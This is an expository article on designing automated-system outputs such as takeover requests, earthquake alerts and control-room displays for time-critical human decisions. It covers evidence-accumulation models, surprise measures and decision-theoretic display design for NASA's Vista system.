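# Designing automated-system outputs for fast human decisions in driving and disaster response

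## Time-critical decisions and the systems that inform them

Some decisions are useful only if people make them within seconds or minutes, and automated systems now prompt many of them. For example, a car detects that it cannot handle the road ahead, a seismic network detects an earthquake, or control-room software ranks the ambulances that could reach a casualty. The system does not or cannot act itself, so a person must. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, includes how to design the system's output for these decisions. An output is anything the system presents to the person, such as a display, warning, request, explanation or recommendation.

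A driver on a motorway is reading on a tablet while the car steers and brakes. The seat vibrates, a chime sounds and a symbol lights up on the dashboard. This is a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. In the driving-simulator study *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe four steps that must follow. The driver looks up from the tablet to the road, scans the traffic and decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the wheel and pedals, and then steers or brakes, which is the only step that changes the car's path.

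An earthquake early warning can reach a resident at home before she feels any shaking. Her phone sounds an alarm she has never heard before and displays an earthquake warning with an instruction to take cover. Seismometers near the epicentre have detected the first, weaker waves, and the warning travels faster than the slower waves that do most of the damage. She has to understand the alarm, believe it and get under a table before those waves arrive.

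### Time budget and time pressure

The time budget is the time between a system's output and the moment after which action comes too late. It depends on the situation and is often easy to calculate. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so a budget of 7 seconds corresponds to about 194 metres of road. If the driver spends two seconds putting down a tablet, the car covers about 56 of those metres in that time.

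Researchers often measure the time available to a driver up to the collision itself, which overstates how long she has to respond. A driver who brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If a stationary obstacle is 194 metres away, she must start braking after little more than 5 seconds. The time available also depends on the obstacle's speed. In the simulator that Eriksson and colleagues used, the car drove at 110 km/h towards a vehicle doing 58 km/h, and the takeover request came 12 seconds from collision, when the gap was about 173 metres. If the vehicle ahead had been stationary, the car would have covered that gap in less than 6 seconds.

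The warning time from an earthquake alert is the time the damaging waves take to arrive minus the time needed to detect the earthquake and deliver the alert. Suppose the waves travel at 3.5 kilometres a second and a resident lives 100 kilometres from the epicentre. The waves take about 29 seconds to reach her, so if detection and delivery take 10 seconds, she has about 19 seconds to act. Someone 30 kilometres from the epicentre gets no warning, because the shaking arrives in under 9 seconds, before the alert.

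Time pressure is the hurry and stress that a deadline causes, usually with some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. It does not always match the time budget. A driver who has not noticed the car drifting out of its lane may have almost no time left and feel no pressure, while a shrill alarm can rush someone who has a minute to spare. An earlier literature review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Eriksson and colleagues summarise, found that drivers took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control when they were under no time pressure. Part of any measured takeover time therefore reflects how hurried the driver felt more than how fast that driver could have been.

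The simulator study also draws on the contextual control model, a theory of how people control their actions. The model predicts that people make better tactical decisions when they have more time or the situation is more predictable. A designer can influence either factor. An earlier output gives people more time, and when the hazard does not allow one, a more informative output may help them use the remaining seconds better.

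*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets legal rules for how cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane must ask the driver to take over, which it calls a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and within 4 seconds the car must escalate it and include a warning that the driver can feel.

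Escalating the takeover request puts more pressure on the driver but does not give them more time. The car keeps driving and may not begin an automatic stop until at least 10 seconds after the request began, unless a severe failure forces it to start immediately. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. It must also suspend films and other non-driving content on its own screens, but this does not prevent the driver from using a tablet.

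### Kinds of output

A continuous display, such as a speedometer, an icon showing that the automation is active, or a control-room map of ambulances, is always present. The other kinds usually appear when something triggers them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025), a set of fourteen design rules, favours triggered displays, icons and short sounds for simple and fairly certain situations, and graphs and other displays that stay in view for complex and uncertain ones.

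Warnings and takeover requests can look and sound alike, but they affect responsibility differently. A warning reports a hazard and leaves the person's job unchanged. For this reason, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, excludes warning systems from its widely used scale of driving automation. A takeover request transfers a task. SAE's earlier summary table, *Automated Driving*, defines it as notice that the driver should "promptly begin or resume" driving. A person who ignores a collision warning is still driving, while a person who ignores a takeover request leaves the driving to a car that has reached its limits.

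An explanation gives a reason ("roadworks ahead") and a recommendation names an action ("brake", "send the ambulance from the north station"). Real outputs mix these. The warning on the resident's phone included a recommendation, and a takeover request can come with or without a reason. Each addition may help, but taking it in uses some of the limited time the person has to respond.

### Four stages that automation can support

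Designers can also sort outputs by which part of the person's work each one supports. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Their model has four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information, from noticing something to acting on it.

| Stage | In driving | In a disaster |
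|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A marker on the windscreen picks out a slow vehicle ahead | River gauges send water levels to a control room |
| Analysing information | A coloured overlay shows whether the next lane is free | A flood model estimates which streets will be under water in two hours |
| Selecting a decision | An arrow tells the driver to brake or change lane | A dispatch tool proposes which ambulance to send |
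| Carrying out the action | The car brakes by itself | A train brakes automatically on an earthquake signal |

A system can support one stage heavily and another not at all. This is useful during a takeover request, when the car can no longer drive safely and so cannot support the last stage, but its sensors and software may still be good enough to help with the other three. Eriksson and colleagues built displays based on this reasoning and tested them on 25 drivers, who played a game on a tablet fixed in the centre console until the seat vibrated. In the baseline condition, drivers got only the vibration. The other three conditions each added a display to the windscreen view: a sphere around the slow vehicle, either a green carpet on a free lane or a red barrier along an occupied one, or an arrow showing which manoeuvre to make. None of the visual displays significantly changed the drivers'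 first reaction, but the carpet and the arrow improved their decisions, leading to more correct choices between braking and changing lane.

The stages do not specify how much say the person keeps. A report on aviation automation by MITRE, an American research organisation, presents them alongside a scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995). At the low end of the scale, the system only makes suggestions. At higher levels, it decides but the person must agree, then it acts unless the person vetoes, and at the top the person has no role. A dispatch tool could do the same analysis at any of these levels. A short deadline makes the middle levels less useful. For example, a veto is of little use to a dispatcher who needs 10 seconds to check a proposal that takes effect after 5 seconds.

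### Who watches the road at Levels 2 and 3

Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The SAE scale describes this change for drivers, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself everywhere. Most research on takeovers concerns two levels in the middle.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In a public chart, SAE (2021) tells the driver, "You must constantly supervise". At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, treats anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

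Drivers must stay awake while using Level 3 automation. In SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user", who must be receptive to takeover requests and to vehicle failures that affect the driving. The United Nations regulation requires the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. The car then warns the driver and, if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, issues a takeover request.

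These definitions assign duties rather than predict behaviour. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. A system can also allow hands-free driving and still be Level 2. According to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), Mercedes-Benz is about to introduce hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h as a Level 2 function, and BMW already offers hands-free driving on selected motorways. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes an American version that overtakes and takes exits by itself. This may feel much like Level 3 to the driver, who must still watch the road.

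Mercedes and BMW have both withdrawn their Level 3 systems. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that BMW's system cost €6,000 and let drivers read emails, but only on motorways and at no more than 60 km/h. The Mercedes system worked at up to 95 km/h. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that China, by contrast, conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025, and that a mandatory standard due to start there in July 2027 will require such cars to monitor whether the driver can take over.

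The level of automation affects how much time the driver has to respond. A Level 3 car must warn the driver when it reaches its limits, but a Level 2 car may give no warning. The driver then has only the time after the hazard comes into view, and may be looking elsewhere for part of it.

### Situation awareness

When a car issues a takeover request with 7 seconds to spare, a driver who has been watching the road may be much better prepared to respond than one who has been reading. The second driver lacks what is usually called situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, unrelated to the SAE levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

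The driver in Eriksson and colleagues' simulator scenario needs all three. The driver has to perceive a slow vehicle ahead and a group of cars approaching in the left lane, understand that the slow vehicle blocks the way and that the left lane is the way around it, and project when the approaching cars will draw level. Those cars are travelling at 150 km/h, 40 km/h faster than the driver's own, so they draw level in about 4.5 seconds from 50 metres back and in about 15 seconds from 165 metres. In the first case the driver should brake, and in the second there is room to change lane. The driver would see cars in the mirror in both cases, so perception alone is not enough to decide. The study also cites a review by De Winter and others, which found that drivers tend to have poorer situation awareness after a long period of not controlling the car. A Level 2 driver is supposed to maintain this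 awareness the whole time, while a Level 3 driver may let it lapse and then has to rebuild it within the time budget.

The same levels apply in a disaster, but over a larger area. An officer in charge of a wildfire response perceives reports and sensor readings, understands that the wind has turned the fire towards a village, and projects whether the only road out will still be open in an hour.

Situation awareness matters so much because people under a deadline seldom compare options at length. In the collection *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), Raanan Lipshitz criticises the notion that a decision is a choice among alternatives, and Jens Rasmussen treats deciding as a process closely tied to acting. The resident with the phone fits their account, because once she understands that shaking is seconds away, she mostly knows what to do.

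### What driving and disasters have in common

It makes sense to study driving and disaster response together, even though they have separate journals, regulators and equipment, because in both a person must act on a system's output before a short deadline, in a rare event, and a mistake can do serious harm. Rarity is probably the hardest of these conditions to design for. A driver may go months without an urgent takeover request and a resident may hear the earthquake alarm once in her life, so the output has to work for people who have had no practice with it. The drivers in the simulator, by contrast, had read a description of each display beforehand and met a takeover request about every 110 seconds. Acting unnecessarily can also do harm, as failing to act can. Braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end crash, and an unnecessary evacuation costs money and may make people slower to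 leave the next time.

A driver taking over from an automated system has seconds to act, as does someone who receives an earthquake alert. A dispatcher typically has about a minute, and a flood or hurricane may leave people hours. People with more time can look for confirmation, call relatives or dispute the recommendation, and an output that suits a driver may give them far too little information.

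The number of people who receive an output also matters. A takeover request reaches one driver, whose state the car can monitor. A public warning reaches a whole city, including people who are asleep, cannot read the language or are already on the road. If they all follow the same advice, they may block the only way out. In a control room, the output goes to a team whose members need a shared understanding of the situation. Drivers can check an output by looking through the windscreen, but residents cannot see an earthquake coming, and dispatchers learn about an accident only through callers and screens. If nobody responds, a Level 3 car can usually bring itself to a stop, but no system will move the residents of a flooded street to high ground.

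## How a fast decision forms as evidence arrives

A driver who has just received a takeover request may have a second or two to choose between braking and changing lane. Each glance at the road adds some information, but a single glance can mislead, because a car in the mirror may look further away than it is. Psychologists describe such decisions with evidence accumulation models, in which noisy evidence builds up over time until it reaches a boundary and triggers a response. The models predict both how long people take and how often they choose wrongly, so designers can use them to reason about how a display or an alarm might affect both.

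### The parts of the drift-diffusion model

The best-known of these is the drift-diffusion model. It represents the driver's evidence as a single number, D. Positive values favour changing lane and negative values favour braking. D starts at or near zero and wanders until it reaches +a, when the driver changes lane, or −a, when the driver brakes. In each short interval dt it changes by

dD = v dt + σ dW

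The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. A clear view of an empty lane gives a large positive drift, and fog gives a small one. The noise term, σ dW, adds a random amount in each interval dt, with mean zero and variance σ² dt. It explains why the same driver can respond at different times or in different ways in the same situation.

Waiting improves accuracy because the evidence grows faster than the noise. Without boundaries, D would average vt after t seconds, with a standard deviation of σ√t. If v and σ were both 1, D would be on the correct side of zero 69% of the time after a quarter of a second, 84% after one second and 98% after four.

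The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence the driver requires before acting, so a cautious driver has a wide one. The starting point is closer to one boundary if the driver already favours that response, for example because she expects to have to brake. Non-decision time covers what happens before and after evidence accumulates, such as hearing the chime and moving a foot to the pedal. If the only uncertainty is when the driver will brake, the model needs just one boundary and predicts only the timing of the action.

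### Trading accuracy for speed

If D starts at zero and σ = 1, the probability of reaching the correct boundary first is 1/(1 + exp(−2va)). The mean decision time is (a/v)·tanh(va), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The second formula follows from the first because the average final value of D, including decisions that end at the wrong boundary, is a·tanh(va), and D changes at an average rate of v.

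| | Drift v | Boundary a | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Less caution | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Clearer evidence | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| Clearer evidence and less caution | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 s |

Halving the boundary (the amount of evidence needed for a decision) saves about half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 15 metres, but raises errors from 12% to 27%. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. If a shrill alarm only makes drivers feel hurried, and hurry lowers the boundary, they decide faster but make more errors. Clearer evidence increases the drift (the rate at which evidence accumulates), and doubling the drift makes decisions both faster and more accurate. If the boundary is also halved, drivers match the baseline accuracy in a quarter of the time.

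If the baseline driver starts halfway to the correct boundary, she chooses correctly 97% of the time and takes 0.44 seconds on average. Her accuracy falls to 64% and her average time is 0.79 seconds if she starts halfway to the wrong one. A recommendation that shifted the starting point would therefore help only if it was usually right.

Non-decision time adds to every figure in the last column but does not affect accuracy. For a driver who has to put down a tablet, it may be longer than the decision itself, and better evidence will not shorten it.

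### Evidence that grows during the decision

The worked example has a constant drift, which suits a laboratory task where the image on the screen doesn't change. In traffic, the evidence changes while the driver is deciding. The standard example is looming, the growth of an approaching object's image on the retina. For an object straight ahead, the visual angle grows at a rate of roughly the object's width times the closing speed, divided by the square of the distance. Halving the distance at the same closing speed therefore quadruples the rate.

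A driver travelling at 100 km/h is 194 metres from a stationary car 7 seconds before hitting it. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, its image grows by only 0.0013 radians a second at that distance. Driver models often include a rate below which people cannot notice the growth, and researchers have used 0.005 radians a second. The image reaches that rate at 100 metres, 3.6 seconds before collision. Hard braking from this speed takes about 48 metres, so the driver then has less than 2 seconds to start braking. A driver who looks up at a takeover request 7 seconds before collision will see a car ahead but almost no sign that she is closing in on it. A marker that identifies the car as stationary could give her that evidence several seconds before she could notice the image growing.

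Modellers handle this by letting the drift follow the looming, so that evidence builds up slowly at first and then faster. Two simpler rules are a fixed delay, where people respond a set time after the hazard appears, and a fixed threshold, where they respond once the looming reaches a certain level. Suppose the looming rises steadily from zero in two situations, twice as fast in the second as in the first. A fixed delay predicts the same response time in both, while a fixed threshold predicts half the response time in the second. Accumulation without noise predicts a response time 29% shorter in the second, with the looming 41% higher at the moment of response. Experiments that vary how fast a hazard develops can therefore distinguish the three rules.

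### How well accumulation describes road users

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to braking, steering, overtaking, crossing the road and similar actions. Of the seven that compared accumulation with a fixed threshold, five had results more consistent with accumulation, one showed a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. Recordings of real rear-end collisions and near misses also count against a fixed delay, because drivers responded sooner when the danger developed faster.

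The support is less independent than it appears from these counts. Only three of the five favourable publications fitted both kinds of model to the same data. Two of the five analyse one dataset, and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. The reviewers disclose that 23 of the 28 publications have at least one of them as a co-author.

Accumulation models do not consistently predict behavior better than other models. In one comparison, a statistical regression predicted brake timing better. In another, a model that combined a perceptual threshold with a choice rule matched pedestrians' crossing decisions in more conditions than an accumulation model did, although the researchers reused the accumulation model without refitting it. The evidence therefore supports accumulation more strongly as an explanation of when people respond than as the best way to predict everything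 they do.

Only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on observations, conditions or datasets that the researchers had not used to fit it. Such tests matter because some of the models have up to about twenty adjustable parameters, which can compensate for one another. A driver who responds late may accumulate evidence slowly (a low drift) or need more evidence before responding (a high boundary), and researchers cannot always tell which from a good fit. Fourteen publications fitted a single set of parameters to everyone's pooled data, and those parameters may not describe any individual driver.

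Some models represent growing urgency with a boundary that falls as the hazard approaches, so the driver needs less evidence to decide. Mohammad and co-workers fitted only falling boundaries to overtaking decisions in 2023, but a year later they found that a fixed boundary explained the same data about as well. Two other studies in the review found that people required the least evidence at intermediate times to arrival and more at both shorter and longer ones, a pattern that a steadily falling boundary cannot produce.

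*Deciding When to Go* applies drift-diffusion models to drivers meeting at a narrow passage. With looming added to the drift, the models better explained decisions to wait at short distances, but their predicted reaction times were not more accurate overall. The models generalized to other datasets, including online experiments, and to a related task.

### Accumulation models of takeovers

Bontje and colleagues excluded takeovers from automation, so their findings apply to drivers and pedestrians who were in control throughout. There is some reason to expect the models to apply to takeovers too. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) reviewed the experiments of the time in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*. They found that drivers respond in takeovers much as they do in manual emergencies, but with a delay, and they considered accumulation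 models promising. The delay could arise because drivers need time to look up and grasp the wheel (non-decision time), or because evidence builds up more slowly after inattention. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes from the total takeover time alone.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, fitted a drift-diffusion model to simulator takeovers by 64 drivers, half of them novices. A tone 150 metres before roadworks signalled the drivers to take over. They were travelling at 40 or 100 km/h, by day or night, with streetlights spaced closely or widely to change how fast the scene seemed to flow past. Each driver also read that the system had either needed two human interventions in 1,000 kilometres of testing and ranked second among its rivals, or needed nine and ranked fourteenth. The simulated car behaved the same way whichever description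 they read.

In the fitted model, higher speed and a faster visual flow raised the drift, experienced drivers had a higher boundary, and drivers who had read the favourable description had a longer non-decision time. The model's predictions differed from the observed takeover times by 0.076 seconds on average, compared with 0.251 seconds for a model without any of these factors.

However, Sheng and colleagues decided beforehand which factor would affect which parameter. They also tried letting every factor act on the drift, which gave an error of 0.216 seconds, but they did not test other pairings, such as experience acting on the drift and speed on the boundary. They calculated the errors on the same trials they used to fit the models. Their arrangement describes these drivers well, but the results do not establish that experience makes drivers more cautious rather than slower to take in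 the scene. Every driver also heard the same kind of tone, so Sheng and colleagues' advice on timing warnings by speed and visual flow goes beyond what they tested.

Drivers also take over without a request. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a model of voluntary takeovers in a simulator, in which drivers accumulate evidence from vehicle spacing and task pressure. Takeovers surged between 30 and 50 seconds into the run, while the vehicles were recovering from a planned disturbance. The estimates of drift and boundary rose together, which again makes it hard to attribute a late intervention to one or the other.

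### Which parts an output might change

A designer would like to know which parameter each output affects. The table sets plausible links beside the tests that bear on them.

| Part of the model | How an output might change it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A marker or light makes the hazard, or another vehicle's intention, clearer | In the review by Bontje and colleagues, a signal on the outside of a car added a fixed amount of evidence for pedestrians deciding whether to cross. Estimates for brake lights range from a large contribution to none. |
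| Boundary | An urgent alarm makes people settle for less evidence | Not tested for alarms. Support for boundaries that fall as a hazard approaches is mixed. |
| Starting point | Advance notice or a recommendation makes one response more likely from the outset | Not tested for messages. In overtaking, the starting point moved towards overtaking at higher speeds. |
| Noise | A steadier display makes the evidence less erratic | Not tested for displays. One study found that mental load weakens the response to evidence. |
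| Non-decision time | A vibration or sound reaches a driver who is looking away | Sheng and colleagues linked it to the description of the system, but assigned that link in advance. |

Research on the light signal for pedestrians comes closest to testing an output directly. It suggests that a light can act as a one-time addition to the evidence people get from seeing the car move, though this rests on a single publication. Brake lights are harder to assess because they usually come on just as the car ahead starts to loom, so an experiment has to separate the two cues to measure what the lights add.

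An automated car's movement can also influence people's decisions. In an experiment by Zgonnikov and co-workers, which the review includes, 19 drivers in a simulator decided whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming automated car. The car briefly slowed down or sped up, then returned to its original speed. The drivers' decisions were sensitive to the slowing but not to the speeding up. The simplest explanation of the data was a model in which drivers start out leaning towards going and decide once the evidence reaches a fixed boundary.

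The model may also explain why the carpet and arrow displays that Eriksson and colleagues tested improved drivers' choices without speeding up their first reaction. A driver may first decide to respond to the vibration and then decide which manoeuvre to make. The displays would raise the drift of the second decision, but the first would already be under way. Fitting the model to both the choices and their timing could test this explanation.

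### When the clock starts

Measuring a response time requires a starting point, and a takeover request provides one. Sheng and colleagues measured from the tone until the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake by 10%. The tone marks only the start of the request, though. Evidence about the lane to the left begins to arrive when the driver looks at it, perhaps a second or more later.

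Many Level 2 takeovers happen without a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures how long before or after the automation disengaged the driver first acted, using the disengagement time logged by the car. Every takeover has this reference point, but it does not show when the driver first noticed a reason to intervene.

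Timing a driver's response from a visible event can also be misleading. If the car ahead brakes for a red light that both drivers can see, the following driver learns nothing new from its brake lights and may not respond until much later. Her response would look dangerously slow if it were timed from the brake lights. In head-on conflicts, drivers follow a stimulus–wait–response pattern, according to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026). A driver who sees an oncoming car drift over the line may reasonably wait to see whether it drifts back, and timing from the first drift counts this wait as reaction time.

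Experimenters can avoid some of these problems through how they design the experiment. Bontje and colleagues review one left-turn experiment in which the oncoming car appeared the instant the driver stopped at the line, and another in which an obstruction hid the junction until the decision could begin. On real roads, researchers need a rule that applies to situations nobody designed.

### Surprise as a number

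One such rule starts the clock when something happens that the driver did not expect. To apply it, researchers must measure surprise, here meaning a mismatch between beliefs and events rather than a feeling. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), who work at the self-driving car operator Waymo, compared several measures in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. They used a machine-learning model to predict where each nearby vehicle would be over the next few seconds, and treated its predictions as a substitute for a human driver's beliefs.

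The simplest measure of surprise depends only on how improbable an event is. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so an event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. If a driver thinks that a car in the next lane has a 90% chance of carrying on, a 9% chance of slowing down and a 1% chance of cutting in, the cut-in has a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

Surprisal has two practical drawbacks. Even an expected event gets a score above zero, so the car scores 0.15 bits for carrying on as expected. For continuous quantities such as position, the score also depends on how finely the analyst divides the road. Halving the width of each segment roughly halves every probability and raises every score by about 1 bit, although nothing on the road has changed. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose Residual Information, which compares the event with the most likely outcome: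 log₂(highest probability / probability of the event). In the example, carrying on scores zero and the cut-in scores log₂(0.90/0.01), or 6.5 bits. Segment width no longer matters because it affects both probabilities alike.

Other measures treat surprise as a change of belief. Bayesian surprise compares beliefs before and after new evidence by averaging log₂(new probability / old probability) over the possible outcomes, weighted by the new probabilities. If the driver's estimated probability that a car will cut in rises from 1% to 90% when its wheels turn, Bayesian surprise is 5.5 bits. This kind of measure can react early because hard braking changes a car's expected position two seconds from now before it has much effect on the car's current position.

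Bayesian surprise is also above zero for changes that would surprise nobody. For example, a driver following a car on a motorway with its indicator on may think it equally likely that the car is about to change lane or that the indicator was left on by mistake. If the car then changes lane, Bayesian surprise is 1 bit, even though the following driver was prepared for either outcome. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues' Antithesis measure counts only outcomes that were unexpected beforehand and have become more likely. It gives 5.8 bits for the cut-in and zero for this lane change.

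The researchers applied all four measures to two events recorded by Waymo's cars, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise, as they had predicted. The two events illustrate the measures, but because they were specially chosen, they cannot show how often the measures would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. Nobody asked the drivers involved whether they were surprised.

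### Response times in real near-crashes

Engström and colleagues built an account of response timing on the same idea, and Bontje and colleagues' review lists it as a 2024 publication. A driver begins with a belief, such as "the car ahead will keep going". Surprising evidence accumulates against that belief, and the driver brakes or swerves once the evidence reaches a threshold. Response time is measured from the first surprising observation, so it does not start at brake lights the driver expected.

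To test this on real roads, they turned to recordings from an American project that had fitted instruments to the cars of more than 3,000 people. They analysed 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road and showed no sign of drowsiness, alcohol or drugs. Two analysts marked on each video when the first surprising evidence appeared. They then marked when the looming reached 0.05 radians a second, by which time it should have been obvious that the gap was closing. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line was

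response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A driver therefore responds after about 0.6 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after about 1.6 seconds if the danger takes 2 seconds to become obvious. An influential earlier paper proposed a fixed reaction time of 1.25 seconds for brake lights, which is about twice as long as drivers take in the sudden cases and too short for the gradual ones. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains about 30% of the variation in response time between events. Some of the rest probably comes from differences between drivers and from the analysts' judgement about what was surprising.

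The same line's predictions explained 62% of the variance in average response times across four earlier simulator experiments. Those averages ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and the line predicted 2.36 seconds for the slowest. Four averages are too few for a strong test, and a simpler model that used only looming explained 73% of the variance in the same experiments. Surprise is the better predictor when looming is misleading. For example, a driver may deliberately close in on a car that is turning off the road, and the car's growing image is no reason to brake unless the car unexpectedly stops.

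These data test the line but not the accumulation process behind it. Bontje and colleagues point out that Engström's group fitted their accumulation model only to response times that the line had generated. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) tested accumulation more directly. Its simulated driver expects other road users to obey the rules, accumulates surprise when its current plan starts to look unsuitable, and makes a new plan once the total reaches a boundary. It also needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals and can consider only a limited number of plans.

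They adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. With the same settings, it largely matched new data on drivers at a junction where another car failed to give way. When they removed evidence accumulation from the model, the simulated driver responded substantially faster than people do. All of the human drivers were steering for themselves and already had expectations about the cars around them. A driver who looks up from a tablet must first form such expectations, and neither model has been fitted to that situation.

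## Choosing what to display and when to sound an alarm

Clearer evidence can make a decision both faster and more accurate, but it takes time to absorb. Display designers must therefore judge which information is worth that time, and alarm designers must judge how likely a hazard has to be to justify an interruption. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between actions with uncertain results, offers a method for both judgments. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, applied it to the screens used by flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston.

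These engineers monitored the thrusters the Space Shuttle used to manoeuvre in space. In a major manoeuvre, or burn, an engine fired until the Shuttle reached a target velocity. If the readings suggested a fault during a burn, the engineer had to decide whether to continue, halt the burn or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, while halting too soon could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The main screen showed data on all the engines, and engineers could call up other screens that showed trends. Displaying all this data took almost no computing power, but reading it could delay the decision.

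### What extra information is worth

Horvitz and Barry start from a time-dependent utility, u(A, H, t). This is a number for how good the outcome is if the true state of the system is H and the operator takes action A after a delay of t. The operator is uncertain about the state, so the expected utility of an action is its average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H) × u(A, H, t)

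An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose an engineer can only continue or halt a burn, and that without any delay the outcomes have these values:

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Halt | 80 | 60 |

Given the readings on the main screen, the probability of a fault is 20%. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80, and halting is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64, so the engineer continues. But the computer also has trend data that are not on the screen, and given all the data, the probability is 80%. Continuing is then worth only 20, and halting is worth 76.

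The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the gain from showing the extra data. It is the value of the action the engineer would take with the data minus the value of the action she would take without them. Both values use the probabilities from all the data, because those are the best estimate of what will happen whichever screen she sees. Here EVRI is 76 − 20 = 56.

EVRI is zero if the extra data would not change the decision. In this example, halting becomes the better choice once the probability of a fault passes one third. Trends that raised that probability from 20% to 30% would be worth nothing, and trends that raised it to 40% would be worth 8 points.

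EVRI can also be negative. Suppose a broken sensor shows low fuel pressure, and this reading alone would raise the engineer's estimate of the probability of a fault to 60%. The full data, which include signs that the sensor has failed, put the probability at 10%. If the display showed only the pressure, she would halt, which is worth 62, instead of continuing, which is worth 90. Displaying a reading without its context can therefore make the decision worse.

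### The cost of reading, and who is reading

The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) includes the delay. Suppose that each second of reading takes 5 points off the value of halting, because the faulty engine is still firing, and does not affect the value of continuing. If the trends take t seconds to read, their net value is

NEVRI = (76 − 5t) − 20 = 56 − 5t

Showing the data is no longer useful if reading them takes more than 11.2 seconds. A page of graphs that takes 15 seconds to read would be useless, even though its data are important. A one-line summary that led to the same decision in 2 seconds would be worth 46 points.

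Both measures assume an expert who draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) replaces the expert with a model of the actual user, which gives the probability of each action for each possible display. Suppose a trainee who sees only the main screen continues 90% of the time and halts 10% of the time. The average value of her decision is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 76 = 25.6. With the trend panel added, she halts 60% of the time, but reading it takes her 4 seconds, which lowers the value of halting to 56. Her average is then 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 20 = 41.6, so the EVDI is 16 points. The same panel is worth 36 points to an expert who reads at the same speed. It improves the trainee's average only if she can read it in less than 9.3 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for the expert.

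Finding the best display would in principle mean checking every combination of readings, and 20 readings have more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest simpler methods. The computer can keep a fixed core of data on the screen and test whether adding one group of related readings would help. It can also leave every reading on the screen and highlight the most valuable ones, which is safer because nothing disappears.

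### The Vista system

Vista, the software that came out of this work, calculated the probability of each fault with a Bayesian network, a model of how causes and effects make one another more or less likely. The network included sensor faults as well as engine faults. A version called Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista-II listed the possible faults by likelihood and the possible actions by expected utility.

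Each engine system had its own panel, which could expand from a short summary to a full set of readings. The panels kept their positions relative to one another as they grew and shrank, so engineers did not have to search for them. This matters in an emergency, when people would lose time searching a screen that had rearranged itself.

In *Vista Goes Online*, Barry, Horvitz and colleagues describe how engineers could control what the program displayed. One slider set the fault probability above which the detailed diagnosis replaced the summary. Another set the probability above which the program stopped updating its diagnosis, because some faults are easy to recognize at first but later begin to resemble a different fault. Engineers could also override the automatic choice and open any display from a menu.

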